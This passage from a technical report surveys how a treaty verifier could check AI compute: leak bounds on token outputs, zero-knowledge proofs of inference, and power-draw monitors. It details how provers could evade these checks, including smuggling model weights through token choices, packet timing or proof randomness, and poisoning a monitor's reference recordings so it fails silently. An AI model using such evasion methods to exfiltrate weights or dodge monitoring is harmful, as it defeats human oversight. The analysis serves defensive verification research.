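For each position in an answer, Rinberg and colleagues work out which tokens an honest server could plausibly have produced with that seed, given ordinary rounding differences. If there are *k* such tokens, the recorded one can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits. This method doesn't involve guessing how an attacker would behave. In their experiments, rounding made the next token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions.

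Honest servers occasionally produce a token outside this set. The method classifies such a token as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff at the top eight, a suspicious token counts as 3 bits, while a dangerous one counts as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, which is about 17.2 bits for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

The tests used 500 real chat prompts and four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could send less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum without raising an alarm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* converts this to about 0.1 bits per token.

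The false-positive rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 percent in their abstract and as 0.01 percent in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, about 6 percent of honest 600-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at 0.01 percent, and nearly all would at 1 percent.

They also prove a tighter limit for a recipient who doesn't know the seed. If 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, this limit is little more than 0.02 bits per token. It probably helps a company facing thieves more than it helps a treaty verifier, because a prover has to keep its seeds for later audits and could pass them to the recipient.

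### What a large cluster could leak

A tenth of a bit per token sounds negligible, but large clusters produce a lot of tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 megabits per second, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. Without any checking, the same tokens could carry it out in about 19 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues estimate more than 200 days because their example company sends out only about a terabyte of data a day.

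The 40-megabit figure is a worst case in which every GPU works at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. The cluster would then produce 35 trillion tokens a day, about twice Google's daily volume based on the monthly figure given earlier. A real site of this size would probably leak less, but even a tenth of the worst-case rate would be enough to smuggle the model out in under a month.

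The limit is much tighter between racks if each rack has its own interlock. At the same rate per GPU, a rack with 72 GPUs could send about 1.8 kilobytes of unexplained information per second. The 27-gigabyte compressed update from the earlier example of low-communication training would take almost six months to send, compared with 46 minutes under a cap of 10 megabytes per second. So the scheme could be far better at preventing racks from training together than at stopping the site from leaking a finished model.

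### Adding up weak evidence

A prover that leaks slowly has to keep leaking for a long time, so the verifier can combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, first measured how often honest reruns differ. Across four open models, 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens didn't match, and 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one mismatch. When they applied Rinberg and colleagues' classification and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, at least 98 percent of honest streams of 250 answers triggered a false alarm.

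Their alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets, after each answer, that mismatches are more common than on an honest server. The bets also account for the size of the mismatches, since rounding rarely causes large ones. If the server is honest, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. After allowing for errors in estimating the honest mismatch rate, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

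In the tests, this method raised no false alarms. When the sender didn't know the seed, the method caught leaks of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token after a median of 6 to 14 answers. When the sender knew the seed, the method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers for one model, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token for another. At that rate, the 200,000-GPU cluster could send out a terabyte in about a week.

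A real verifier could do better than these tests, because a cluster of this size would produce about 670,000 answers of 600 tokens every second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the honest mismatch rates from only 125 answers per model. With so few, a verifier must assume that even a type of mismatch that never appeared could occur in up to 5.6 percent of honest answers. More data would lower that percentage. The verifier would need to collect the data on a machine it trusts, running the same software and the same kinds of requests, because a prover could make its own baseline look noisier than it is.

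### Failures and other free choices

An operator can also send information by making its equipment appear to fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If each failure cuts off an answer that could be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where the answer stops carries at most log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits. The total is roughly 1,250 bits a day, almost three billion times less than the token estimate.

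This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is based on hardware failures during training, and an inference service may have many more software errors. Details of a failure other than its timing could also carry information, which could raise the figure a few times over. The verifier can look for unusual failure rates in the recorded traffic. If even this leak were too large, the gateway could add fake failures that outside observers couldn't distinguish from real ones.

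Packet timing could carry about 1.9 kilobits of hidden data per second over a 100-gigabit link, even if the gateway released packets only every 10 milliseconds. Packet order could carry much more. The proposed remedy is to send a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order, which would leave only the opening and closing of connections as a way to carry hidden data.

The rules also need to cover everything that accompanies an answer, such as precise timestamps and GPU temperatures. If the prover could freely choose one 64-bit identifier per answer, the identifiers would add about 43 megabits per second, slightly more than the tokens do. An auditor can easily check for such data because it is part of the recorded traffic.

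### What exact replay would change

If honest replay always gave the same tokens, *q* would be 1 for every honest token and the 0.1-bit allowance would disappear. A single confirmed mismatch would then be strong evidence of cheating, so a prover could no longer leak a little information in every answer indefinitely.

Suppose the verifier replays one answer in 100,000, chosen at random, which would mean about 580,000 replays a day for the example cluster. A prover that sends 300,000 false answers then has a 95 percent chance of getting caught. If each false answer has 600 tokens and every token carries the full 17.2 bits, those answers contain about 390 megabytes in total, less than a two-thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

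Exact replay requires a complete log of how the prover ran each computation, and the log must not give the prover new choices. For example, if the prover can freely choose among 256 batch sizes at each step, each choice could in principle convey 8 bits. Over a batch of 64 tokens, that is 0.125 bits per token, slightly more than the allowance that exact replay was meant to remove. The real figure would be much lower because batch size rarely changes a token. Cankaya has shown that ordinary kernels can be replayed exactly, but this possible channel is still a reason to use batch-invariant kernels or a fixed rule for batch sizes.

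Two other proposals would reduce the prover's freedom without exact replay. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that, when several tokens are plausible, the server should choose by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests that the cluster send the scores of about 50 leading tokens to the gateway. The gateway would add just enough noise to mask rounding differences, then choose the token. This would add only microseconds per token, but it would use about 400 kilobytes per second for each GPU and make the gateway part of the model's operation, where before it only recorded traffic.

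### Hidden work that sends out very little

A limit on unexplained information shows how quickly the results of hidden work could have left, but it doesn't rule out such work. How much protection the limit gives depends on the size of the results.

| What leaves the site | At 40 megabits per second | At 1,250 bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model | 2.3 days | about 18 million years |
| The same, compressed 100-fold | 33 minutes | about 175,000 years |
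| 10-kilobyte description of a training method | 2 milliseconds | 64 days |
| 256-bit encryption key | 6 microseconds | 5 hours |

At the lower rate, stealing a model is infeasible, but a useful discovery could still be leaked in a couple of months. Sometimes a single bit would be enough. For example, a developer might use a hidden cluster to test whether a new training method works, and need only a yes or no before using it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* identifies this combination of hidden computation and very short messages as the main remaining risk. The gateway can't rule it out, so the verifier also needs evidence of how the chips spent their time, for example from taps on the backend network.

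The limit also applies only to outgoing data. The design does not restrict hidden messages in incoming requests, so a hidden job could receive instructions and training data much faster than it could return results.

Keeping leaks slow offers little protection if the prover can wait. It could train a model in secret, keep it inside the cluster, and then leave the agreement and carry out the disks. Memory wipes would help, because they would erase a hidden model that the prover couldn't get out before the next wipe.

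## Zero-knowledge proofs in place of recomputation

A replay audit needs a machine that one side supplies and the other may distrust. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the prover does the recomputation on its own hardware and produces a file that shows the result is correct without revealing the weights. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that handles a 400-billion-parameter model. The paper lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development among FlashProve's possible uses.

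### What the proof establishes

The prover first publishes a commitment to its weights. Then, for each record the verifier picks, the prover proves that the model with the committed weights produces the recorded output from the recorded input.

The verifier checks the proof on its own ordinary processor. The prover can generate the proof on its own GPUs, and the verifier doesn't have to trust them, because a wrong computation produces a proof that fails even if the prover has tampered with the hardware. Neither side needs a replay machine that the other would have to trust, so the prover's weights never enter another party's device.

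A list of approved models could be a list of commitments. If the safety tests on a model came with proofs against the same commitment, the verifier would also know that the model in service was the one tested.

The proof usually doesn't hide the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, because the verifier has to know which equations to check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes hiding the architecture too, but leaves hiding one architecture among others for later work.

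FlashProve's verifier is a customer who already has the prompt and the reply, but a treaty verifier should see only the hashes that a network tap recorded. The prover would therefore also have to prove that the hidden text has the recorded hash. The added time looks small. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a different proof system, reports 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte block hashed with BLAKE3, so a 30-kilobyte group of packets would add roughly a millisecond.

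### How a short proof covers a long computation

Many of these systems, including Sable, use the *sumcheck protocol*, which lets a verifier check a sum of billions of terms without adding them up. Suppose the prover claims that *g*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + 3*b* + *ab* adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds over *b* only and sends the result, 5*a* + 3. The verifier puts in *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
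2. The verifier picks a random number for *a*, say 7. The formula gives 38, so the prover now has to show that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 38.
3. The prover sends *g*(7, *b*) = 14 + 10*b*. The values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 24, which add up to 38.
4. The verifier picks a random *b*, say 4. The formula gives 54, and the verifier confirms that *g*(7, 4) is 54.

A prover that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so with billions of possible values for *a*, the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the random point. The prover would then have to claim another false sum in the next round, and the verifier would catch it in the last step. Each variable takes one round, so thirty rounds cover a billion terms.

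A language model's matrix multiplications are sums of this kind. In a real proof, the final value depends on secret weights, so the verifier can't compute it. Instead, the prover opens its commitment at that one point. The prover takes each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages during the proof. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

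### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Proving time has fallen quickly. Peigné and colleagues describe an early system, ZKML, that needed about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM took about 803 seconds on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, and that FlashProve is about as fast per active parameter as Sable is on dense models.

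| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | one pass through the model | 803 s | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | all generated tokens | 86 tokens per minute | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | all tokens of a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 s | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | the next token after a 1,024-token text | 9 s in batches, 59 s alone | yes |

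Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, also spread the work across several machines and reached 1,855 tokens per minute.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the computation FlashProve needs grows with that number rather than with the model's full size. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests. This takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Song points out that "ordinary inference" here means reading a prompt, which a GPU does many tokens at a time. Generating text one token at a time is slower, so the ratio should be lower for a whole chatbot answer.

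A FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. It replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, since a proof needs exact results. It also assumes *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, whereas chatbots usually add some randomness. By default, each proof checks only one output token. Solberg notes an optional mode that checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice. A reply that the operator cut short also passes, as a shorter reply.

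Integer arithmetic is the restriction that would affect operators most. On two sets of text, FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. An honest operator that served the original would therefore fail 200 to 280 of 3,000 checks. To pass, it would have to serve the integer model to everyone. Any loss of speed or quality would then affect every answer, whereas proving adds computation only for the sampled ones. The loss of quality may be tolerable, because Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sable can also prove answers that use randomness, if the seed is fixed in advance.

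Song would instead keep the operator's normal arithmetic and have the prover show that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct within rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every reply and still pass. That might be acceptable to a customer who only wants to know whether a cheaper model is answering, but it would make the check useless under a compute agreement, because a prover could fill those tokens with messages of its own. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. The complete proofs so far are also for much smaller models, and the proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

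### Proving a random sample

The standard objection to zero-knowledge proofs is that they take too much computation. Peigné and colleagues quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply the compute it needs by about 500,000. Even at FlashProve's factor of 72, an operator that proved every answer would need 72 extra GPUs for each GPU serving customers.

But the verifier needs proofs only for the records it picks. FlashProve makes 24 proofs in 221 to 226 seconds, or about 9 seconds each, so one H100 can make roughly 9,000 a day. Checking 3,000 records would probably expose a prover that falsified 0.1 percent of its records, and one H100 can make those 3,000 proofs in less than eight hours. The verifier can check them in about 45 minutes on a 24-core processor, one proof per core. To catch a prover that falsified only 1,000 of OpenRouter's 330 million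 daily requests, the verifier would need about a million proofs a day, which would occupy about 108 GPUs.

Each proof covers one token, so the verifier has to sample tokens instead of answers, and 3,000 checks that find no errors limit the share of false tokens to 0.1 percent. A prover that changed one token in one of every ten 600-token answers would stay well below that limit, and 3,000 checks would catch it only 39 percent of the time.

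Proving only a small sample of requests still tightly limits hidden messages. Suppose the example site uses 200 of its 200,000 GPUs, or 0.1 percent, for proofs. They make about 1.9 million proofs a day, while the site produces 35 trillion tokens. By the time the prover had sent about 56 million false tokens, the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of having caught it. At 17.2 bits each, those tokens could carry 120 megabytes, about an eight-thousandth of a one-terabyte model. This assumes that every request fits within FlashProve's 1,024 tokens and that the deployed model takes no more compute to prove than Llama 4 Maverick.

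A prover could use the proofs themselves to leak data, because they contain random numbers that the prover chooses. At 3,000 proofs a day, they come to 56 gigabytes daily, so in the worst case a prover could hide a one-terabyte model in 18 days of proofs. The verifier should therefore check the proofs on a processor inside the building and send out only the results.

### Long contexts and larger models

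Sampling couldn't have made the slowest systems practical. To prove one token, the prover must also cover all the tokens before it, because the model's internal values depend on them. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as inference and the site sets aside 0.1 percent of its GPUs for proving. If each token could be proved separately, the site could prove one in a billion. If each proof also had to cover 10,000 earlier tokens, the site could prove only about one in ten trillion, or three or four tokens a day.

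FlashProve's much lower overhead removes most of this problem for short texts. Longer ones are harder because the *attention* step compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, attention is about half of Sable's work. Solberg's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B fit the formula

time in seconds ≈ 39 + 41*n* + 12*n*²

where *n* is the length in units of 4,096 tokens. The last two rows of the table extend the formula well beyond the measurements and assume that the GPU's memory suffices.

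| Length of text | Time for one proof | GPUs for 3,000 proofs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s (measured) | 3 |
| 16,384 tokens | 398 s (measured) | 14 |
| 131,072 tokens | 3.8 hours | about 475 |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 9 days | about 28,000 |

Proofs therefore still take too much computation for million-token conversations, but not for ordinary ones. OpenRouter's average request, at 6,000 tokens, is short enough to be practical. Long requests would also appear in a random sample only in proportion to their frequency. If one request in 100 had 131,072 tokens, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, and proving those would occupy five GPUs for a day. For a cluster that mostly runs agents on very long tasks, the verifier would need a different method. One approach, included in Song, is for the prover to commit to the stored intermediate values of a conversation. Song estimates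 that this slows the growth in attention's computation more than a hundredfold.

Larger models are less of a problem. If proving time grows in proportion to the parameters in use, a 1,024-token proof takes about a minute for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and two GPUs can make 3,000 such proofs a day. The prover also needs ordinary memory, about 290 gigabytes for Llama 4 Maverick, but a trillion-parameter model should still fit in a large server. The engineering may be harder, because each new architecture needs an exact integer version and a new set of equations that somebody has to check. Even so, *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that generating proofs for frontier models as fast as the models run is becoming plausible within years, and a verifier that checks only a sample of the outputs doesn't need that speed.

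### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover the gradients and weight updates as well as the model's outputs, over perhaps a million steps. The largest demonstration that Peigné and colleagues found, VeriLoRA, proved one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that speed, proving a million steps would take almost eight years, and frontier training is a much larger job.

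Peigné and colleagues propose checking a sample of steps instead:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its initial weights and a description of the model.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier picks a step. The developer reruns it on ordinary GPUs from saved weights.
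4. The developer proves that the rerun values match the earlier hashes, and that a random selection of the individual calculations is correct.

The proof program checks chosen multiplications and additions from the training step instead of repeating the step, and it uses the same floating-point rounding as the GPU. The description of the model stays private, which would keep the architecture private too. The developer could also prove a claim about the whole run, such as that it used fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact number.

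The target is an overhead of 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million for a run that costs $100 million. Most of this comes from making training exactly repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Hashing added another 1.6 to 3.3 percent, and the proposal assumes that better code will reduce this to 0.5 to 1.5 percent. These figures exclude the overhead of generating the proofs. They are also hard to compare with the 500,000-fold estimate, which applies to proving the entire run.

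Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. One common way of splitting a model across GPUs gives results that aren't repeatable, and the existing fix reduces bandwidth on the links involved by 64 to 89 percent. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic over NVLink. Most current frontier models involve at least one of these.

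Storage limits how far back the verifier can look. For a 405-billion-parameter model, each set of weights takes about 810 gigabytes, and the proposal budgets 81 terabytes for the last 100 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the saved weights go back only 17 minutes. To answer challenges about earlier steps, the developer would have to store far more or repeat part of the run from a checkpoint.

### Faulty circuits

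A proof's reliability depends on the equations behind it, called a *circuit*. If the programmer leaves a condition out of the circuit, a prover can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

Such errors can arise because proof systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a fixed prime. If the prime is 101 and a circuit checks that 60 + 50 = *c*, then both 110 and 9 pass, because 110 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 101. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and at a context of a million tokens one sum in the attention step can reach half the prime. Solberg therefore limits all values so that none can wrap around. A proof for 16,384 tokens also contains about 700 billion table lookups, far more than the prime. The usual method of proving lookups is unsound at that size unless the prover divides them into smaller groups.

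A hidden error of this kind is more dangerous than a missed record in a replay audit, because a prover that found the error could falsify any record, and larger samples wouldn't help. The verifier can limit the damage by requiring the prover to keep its records and asking for new proofs once the circuit is fixed.

Formal verification makes such errors less likely. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the developers don't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code, and that somebody still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the right claims.

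No formal tools cover the program that makes the proofs. An error there shouldn't cause a correct verifier to accept a false statement, but it could expose the weights, so it matters mainly to the operator. Sable illustrates the danger because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, which would take about a week at 3,000 proofs a day.

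### Work the prover did not declare

Even a perfect proof shows only that the declared computation gives the declared result. Song states that such a proof shows that the prover has a correct record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. A prover could compute its customers' answers at a hidden site, send them out through the declared cluster, and train a new model on the declared GPUs, and every proof would still be valid. The verifier would still need guarded cables, memory wipes or some other evidence of how the chips were used.

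In theory, an extension of the memory exhaustion protocol could close this gap. The verifier would keep the machine's memory full of data that looks random to the prover, even while the declared program was running in it:

1. The verifier chooses a secret, reversible way of scrambling small blocks of memory.
2. It sends the prover a scrambled starting memory that fills 99 percent of the machine.
3. It also sends an *obfuscated* program, which the prover can run but can't understand. The program unscrambles the data it needs, carries out one step of the declared computation, and scrambles the result again.
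4. At the end, the prover returns the contents of its memory, and the verifier checks that the computation was correct.

As in the test for an idle chip, the prover couldn't free much memory for a second job without failing the final check.

This scheme is only conjectured to be secure, and only for a simplified machine with no disk and no neighbouring machines. The verifier has to know the declared program to obfuscate it, so the scheme would suit openly available models better than secret ones. Cryptographers have proved that the strongest form of obfuscation is impossible for some programs. A weaker form might be enough, but it is extremely slow. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 200 billion operations per token. If every operation required a run of the obfuscated program, and each run took a millisecond, far faster than known methods allow, a single token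 would take more than six years.

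## Power draw as outside evidence

A valid proof does not show what else the chips were doing. Power draw gives the verifier some evidence, because every computation uses electricity and a meter can measure it on a cable outside the chip.

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a little of its circuitry. The power this takes is roughly

*P* = *αCV*²*f* + *P*₀

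where *C* is the capacitance of all the circuits, *α* the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, *V* the voltage, *f* the clock frequency, and *P*₀ the power the chip draws regardless of its work. Different jobs switch different circuits at different times, so the current in the supply cable rises and falls in a different pattern. In training, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the most recognisable moment is the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for memory and the current dips.

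Chips also measure their own power. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings from nine types of GPU to tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. But the operator's software delivers the readings and could replace them with old ones from a permitted job. The verifier can instead use its own *Rogowski coil*, a loop of wire that clips around a cable and detects changes in the current from its magnetic field. The operator can alter the coil's reading only by altering the current.

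### Confirming that chips are off

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify, with continual checks that it stays off. Inspectors can do most of this checking with a meter on the supply cable, and the cooling system provides a second check. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that ran its chips from a hidden generator would still have to remove the heat. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 2,400 litres of water per second.

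A chip declared "off" should be disconnected, because the power draw of an idle chip varies enough to hide some computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle NVIDIA A100 at 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. With a 5 percent allowance for meter error, the range is 41 watts wide. They also found that running a layer of a real language model took at least 2.5 picojoules per operation. At that rate, 41 watts could power at most about 16 trillion operations per second, or about 5 percent of the chip's rated speed. Across 100,000 supposedly idle chips, that would equal the output of about 5,000 chips running at full rated speed.

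Once chips are working, a verifier can learn much less from their total energy use. The energy per operation on the same A100 varied 25-fold with the number format and the values in the calculation, so a prover can do its declared work using less energy and use the difference for other work. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid extra work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity without raising its energy use above that of an honest run. They calculate that in the worst case, a prover could hide work equal to 116 percent of capacity from the meter. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. Further checks and assumptions lower the limit to 5.9 percent, but one of them requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no method ready for use can yet establish from outside.

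### Learning the pattern of declared work

The pattern of the current is more informative than the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code so they could record what permitted work looks like and later check whether the chips' activity still matched the record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200 with a Rogowski coil and knew of no earlier test that used a sensor outside the chip.

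The test used 23.4 hours of current, sampled about 200,000 times per second. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. Other recordings contained training, either undisguised or in one of five disguises. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and reduce each to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal, such as how its power is spread over frequencies.
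2. Fit a *one-class model* to windows of declared work only. Kimpson's model, an isolation forest, keeps dividing the windows at random cut points. A window unlike the others soon ends up alone, which gives it a high score.
3. Set a threshold that 5 percent of windows exceed in separate recordings of declared work.
4. Start a new window every second, and raise an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

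The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including all five disguises, although it had been given no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day's recordings, which contained 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

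These results are impressive for such a simple sensor, but they come from one GPU running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The continuous test covered only one of the disguises, and 47 of the 188 episodes began while an alarm was already on. Nobody tuned the disguises to beat this detector, and the margin was still thin. The lowest score for the hardest hidden run was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629 that could plausibly have been 0.641.

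The usual alternative is a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp built one from 930 recordings of an H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. It was 97 percent accurate on models it hadn't seen, but less reliable when training was disguised in a new way. It detected only 30 to 74 percent of recordings that used the hardest of four disguises. Adding examples of the other three disguises to its training data raised this to between 48 and 88 percent, and an extra rule that checks for the weight update raised it to at least 98 percent. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent in the cases they measured.

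When Kimpson rebuilt two of these classifiers from the published recordings, one missed a disguised run completely. The other caught it, but also labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The rebuilt versions were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so these results aren't a fair ranking of the classifiers. But they suggest that a classifier from another laboratory needs testing on the operator's own declared work before anyone relies on it.

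### Loud and silent failures

The one-class model needs no examples of cheating, but it depends completely on the reference recordings. Kimpson found that mistakes in those recordings can have opposite effects.

If the inspectors record text generation but forget idling, the failure is hard to miss, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. The failure goes unnoticed if idling is missing from the recordings that the model learns from but present in those that set the threshold. Idling then gets high scores, which raise the threshold enough that training falls below it too. In this version, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of training and raised no alarm on declared work, so the verifier would see the same quiet monitor as on an honest site.

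An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the inspectors record the declared work. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the windows exceed, so once training makes up 5 percent of the windows, the threshold falls among the training scores. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour, was enough to hide the hardest run completely.

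The verifier can test a monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. A test with ordinary training exposes the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 percent of such training, but not the one with 90 seconds of training included in its threshold, which flagged more than 99 percent and still missed the hidden run. The test runs therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as a hidden job would.

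A recording that the operator makes alone is therefore very weak evidence. The verifier's inspectors have to supervise the whole recording and make sure that nothing else can run, for example by wiping the machine, loading the approved program and disconnecting the network. Kimpson compares this to nuclear warhead inspections, in which inspectors compare each warhead with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine. The inspectors also need more than one visit, because in a rough check, references recorded in a single session flagged 29 percent of text generation from other days. Every new kind of workload needs its own recording.

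The prover will want to supervise the sensor, since its recordings could leak valuable information. *Kraken* (2026) describes extracting the parameters of a small neural network from an NVIDIA board with an electromagnetic probe that took 20 billion samples per second. Kimpson's sensor was 100,000 times slower, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95 percent accurate at 38,000 samples per second. The parties could therefore agree to use a slow sensor, keep its recordings in the building and let only the alarms out. A slow sensor should leak far less, though nobody has shown that it leaks nothing valuable.

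### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day. If inspectors could investigate ten a day, automatic checks would have to dismiss 99.996 percent of the alarms without dismissing real training.

This rate is based on only one alarm, so the true rate could be 20 times lower or almost five times higher. The chip was also idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. There were no alarms during those 28 minutes of text generation, but that rules out only rates above 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour for the whole cluster.

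A verifier could pool the alarms by rack and respond only when at least four GPUs in the same rack are in alarm at once, since a large training job should set off most of a rack's 72 GPUs together. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds and false alarms are independent across GPUs, four would coincide in the same rack only about once every two days across the entire cluster. However, a job using three GPUs in every rack, or about 4,000 GPUs at this site, would never trigger the rule.

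Independence is doubtful because a software update or a change in cooling would affect thousands of chips together. Kimpson's model flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next. A shift like that across a whole site would overwhelm any rule based on counting chips.

Follow-up checks also have gaps. The verifier could replay the answers a chip was producing when the alarm went off, but correct answers wouldn't rule out a second job. An idle chip, the source of Kimpson's one false alarm, has no answers to replay.

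Using fewer sensors would also mean fewer alarms. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per chip could require millions of devices, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider a single meter for a whole data centre. In ordinary training, all the GPUs compute together and then pause together to exchange gradients, about once a second, so the building's power draw pulses. Their software tracks the pulse as it speeds up or slows down. The meter needs to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

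In simulations, this method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes and flagged 1 percent of honest five-minute periods, which would mean about three false alarms a day for the whole site. Combining the evidence over a day reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent and still caught 87 percent of runs with the most effective disguise. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

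However, the data centre and its power draw were simulated, and the inference part of the simulation has not been checked against real measurements. Batteries could smooth the pulse, and operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. Some legitimate jobs, such as processing large batches of requests, may also pulse. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) moves the measurement to the electricity grid, which might help find undeclared sites.

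### What the current leaves open

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that a chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and the scores for that work were as high as those for training. It also flagged a run that computed training updates and discarded them all. The verifier still has to find out whether the cause was a fault, an undeclared but harmless job or a violation.

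An operator might be able to replace an approved model with a retrained version without setting off a power monitor's alarm. Two models with the same design but different weights perform the same operations in the same order, so they probably draw current in much the same way. Kimpson used only one model and didn't test this.
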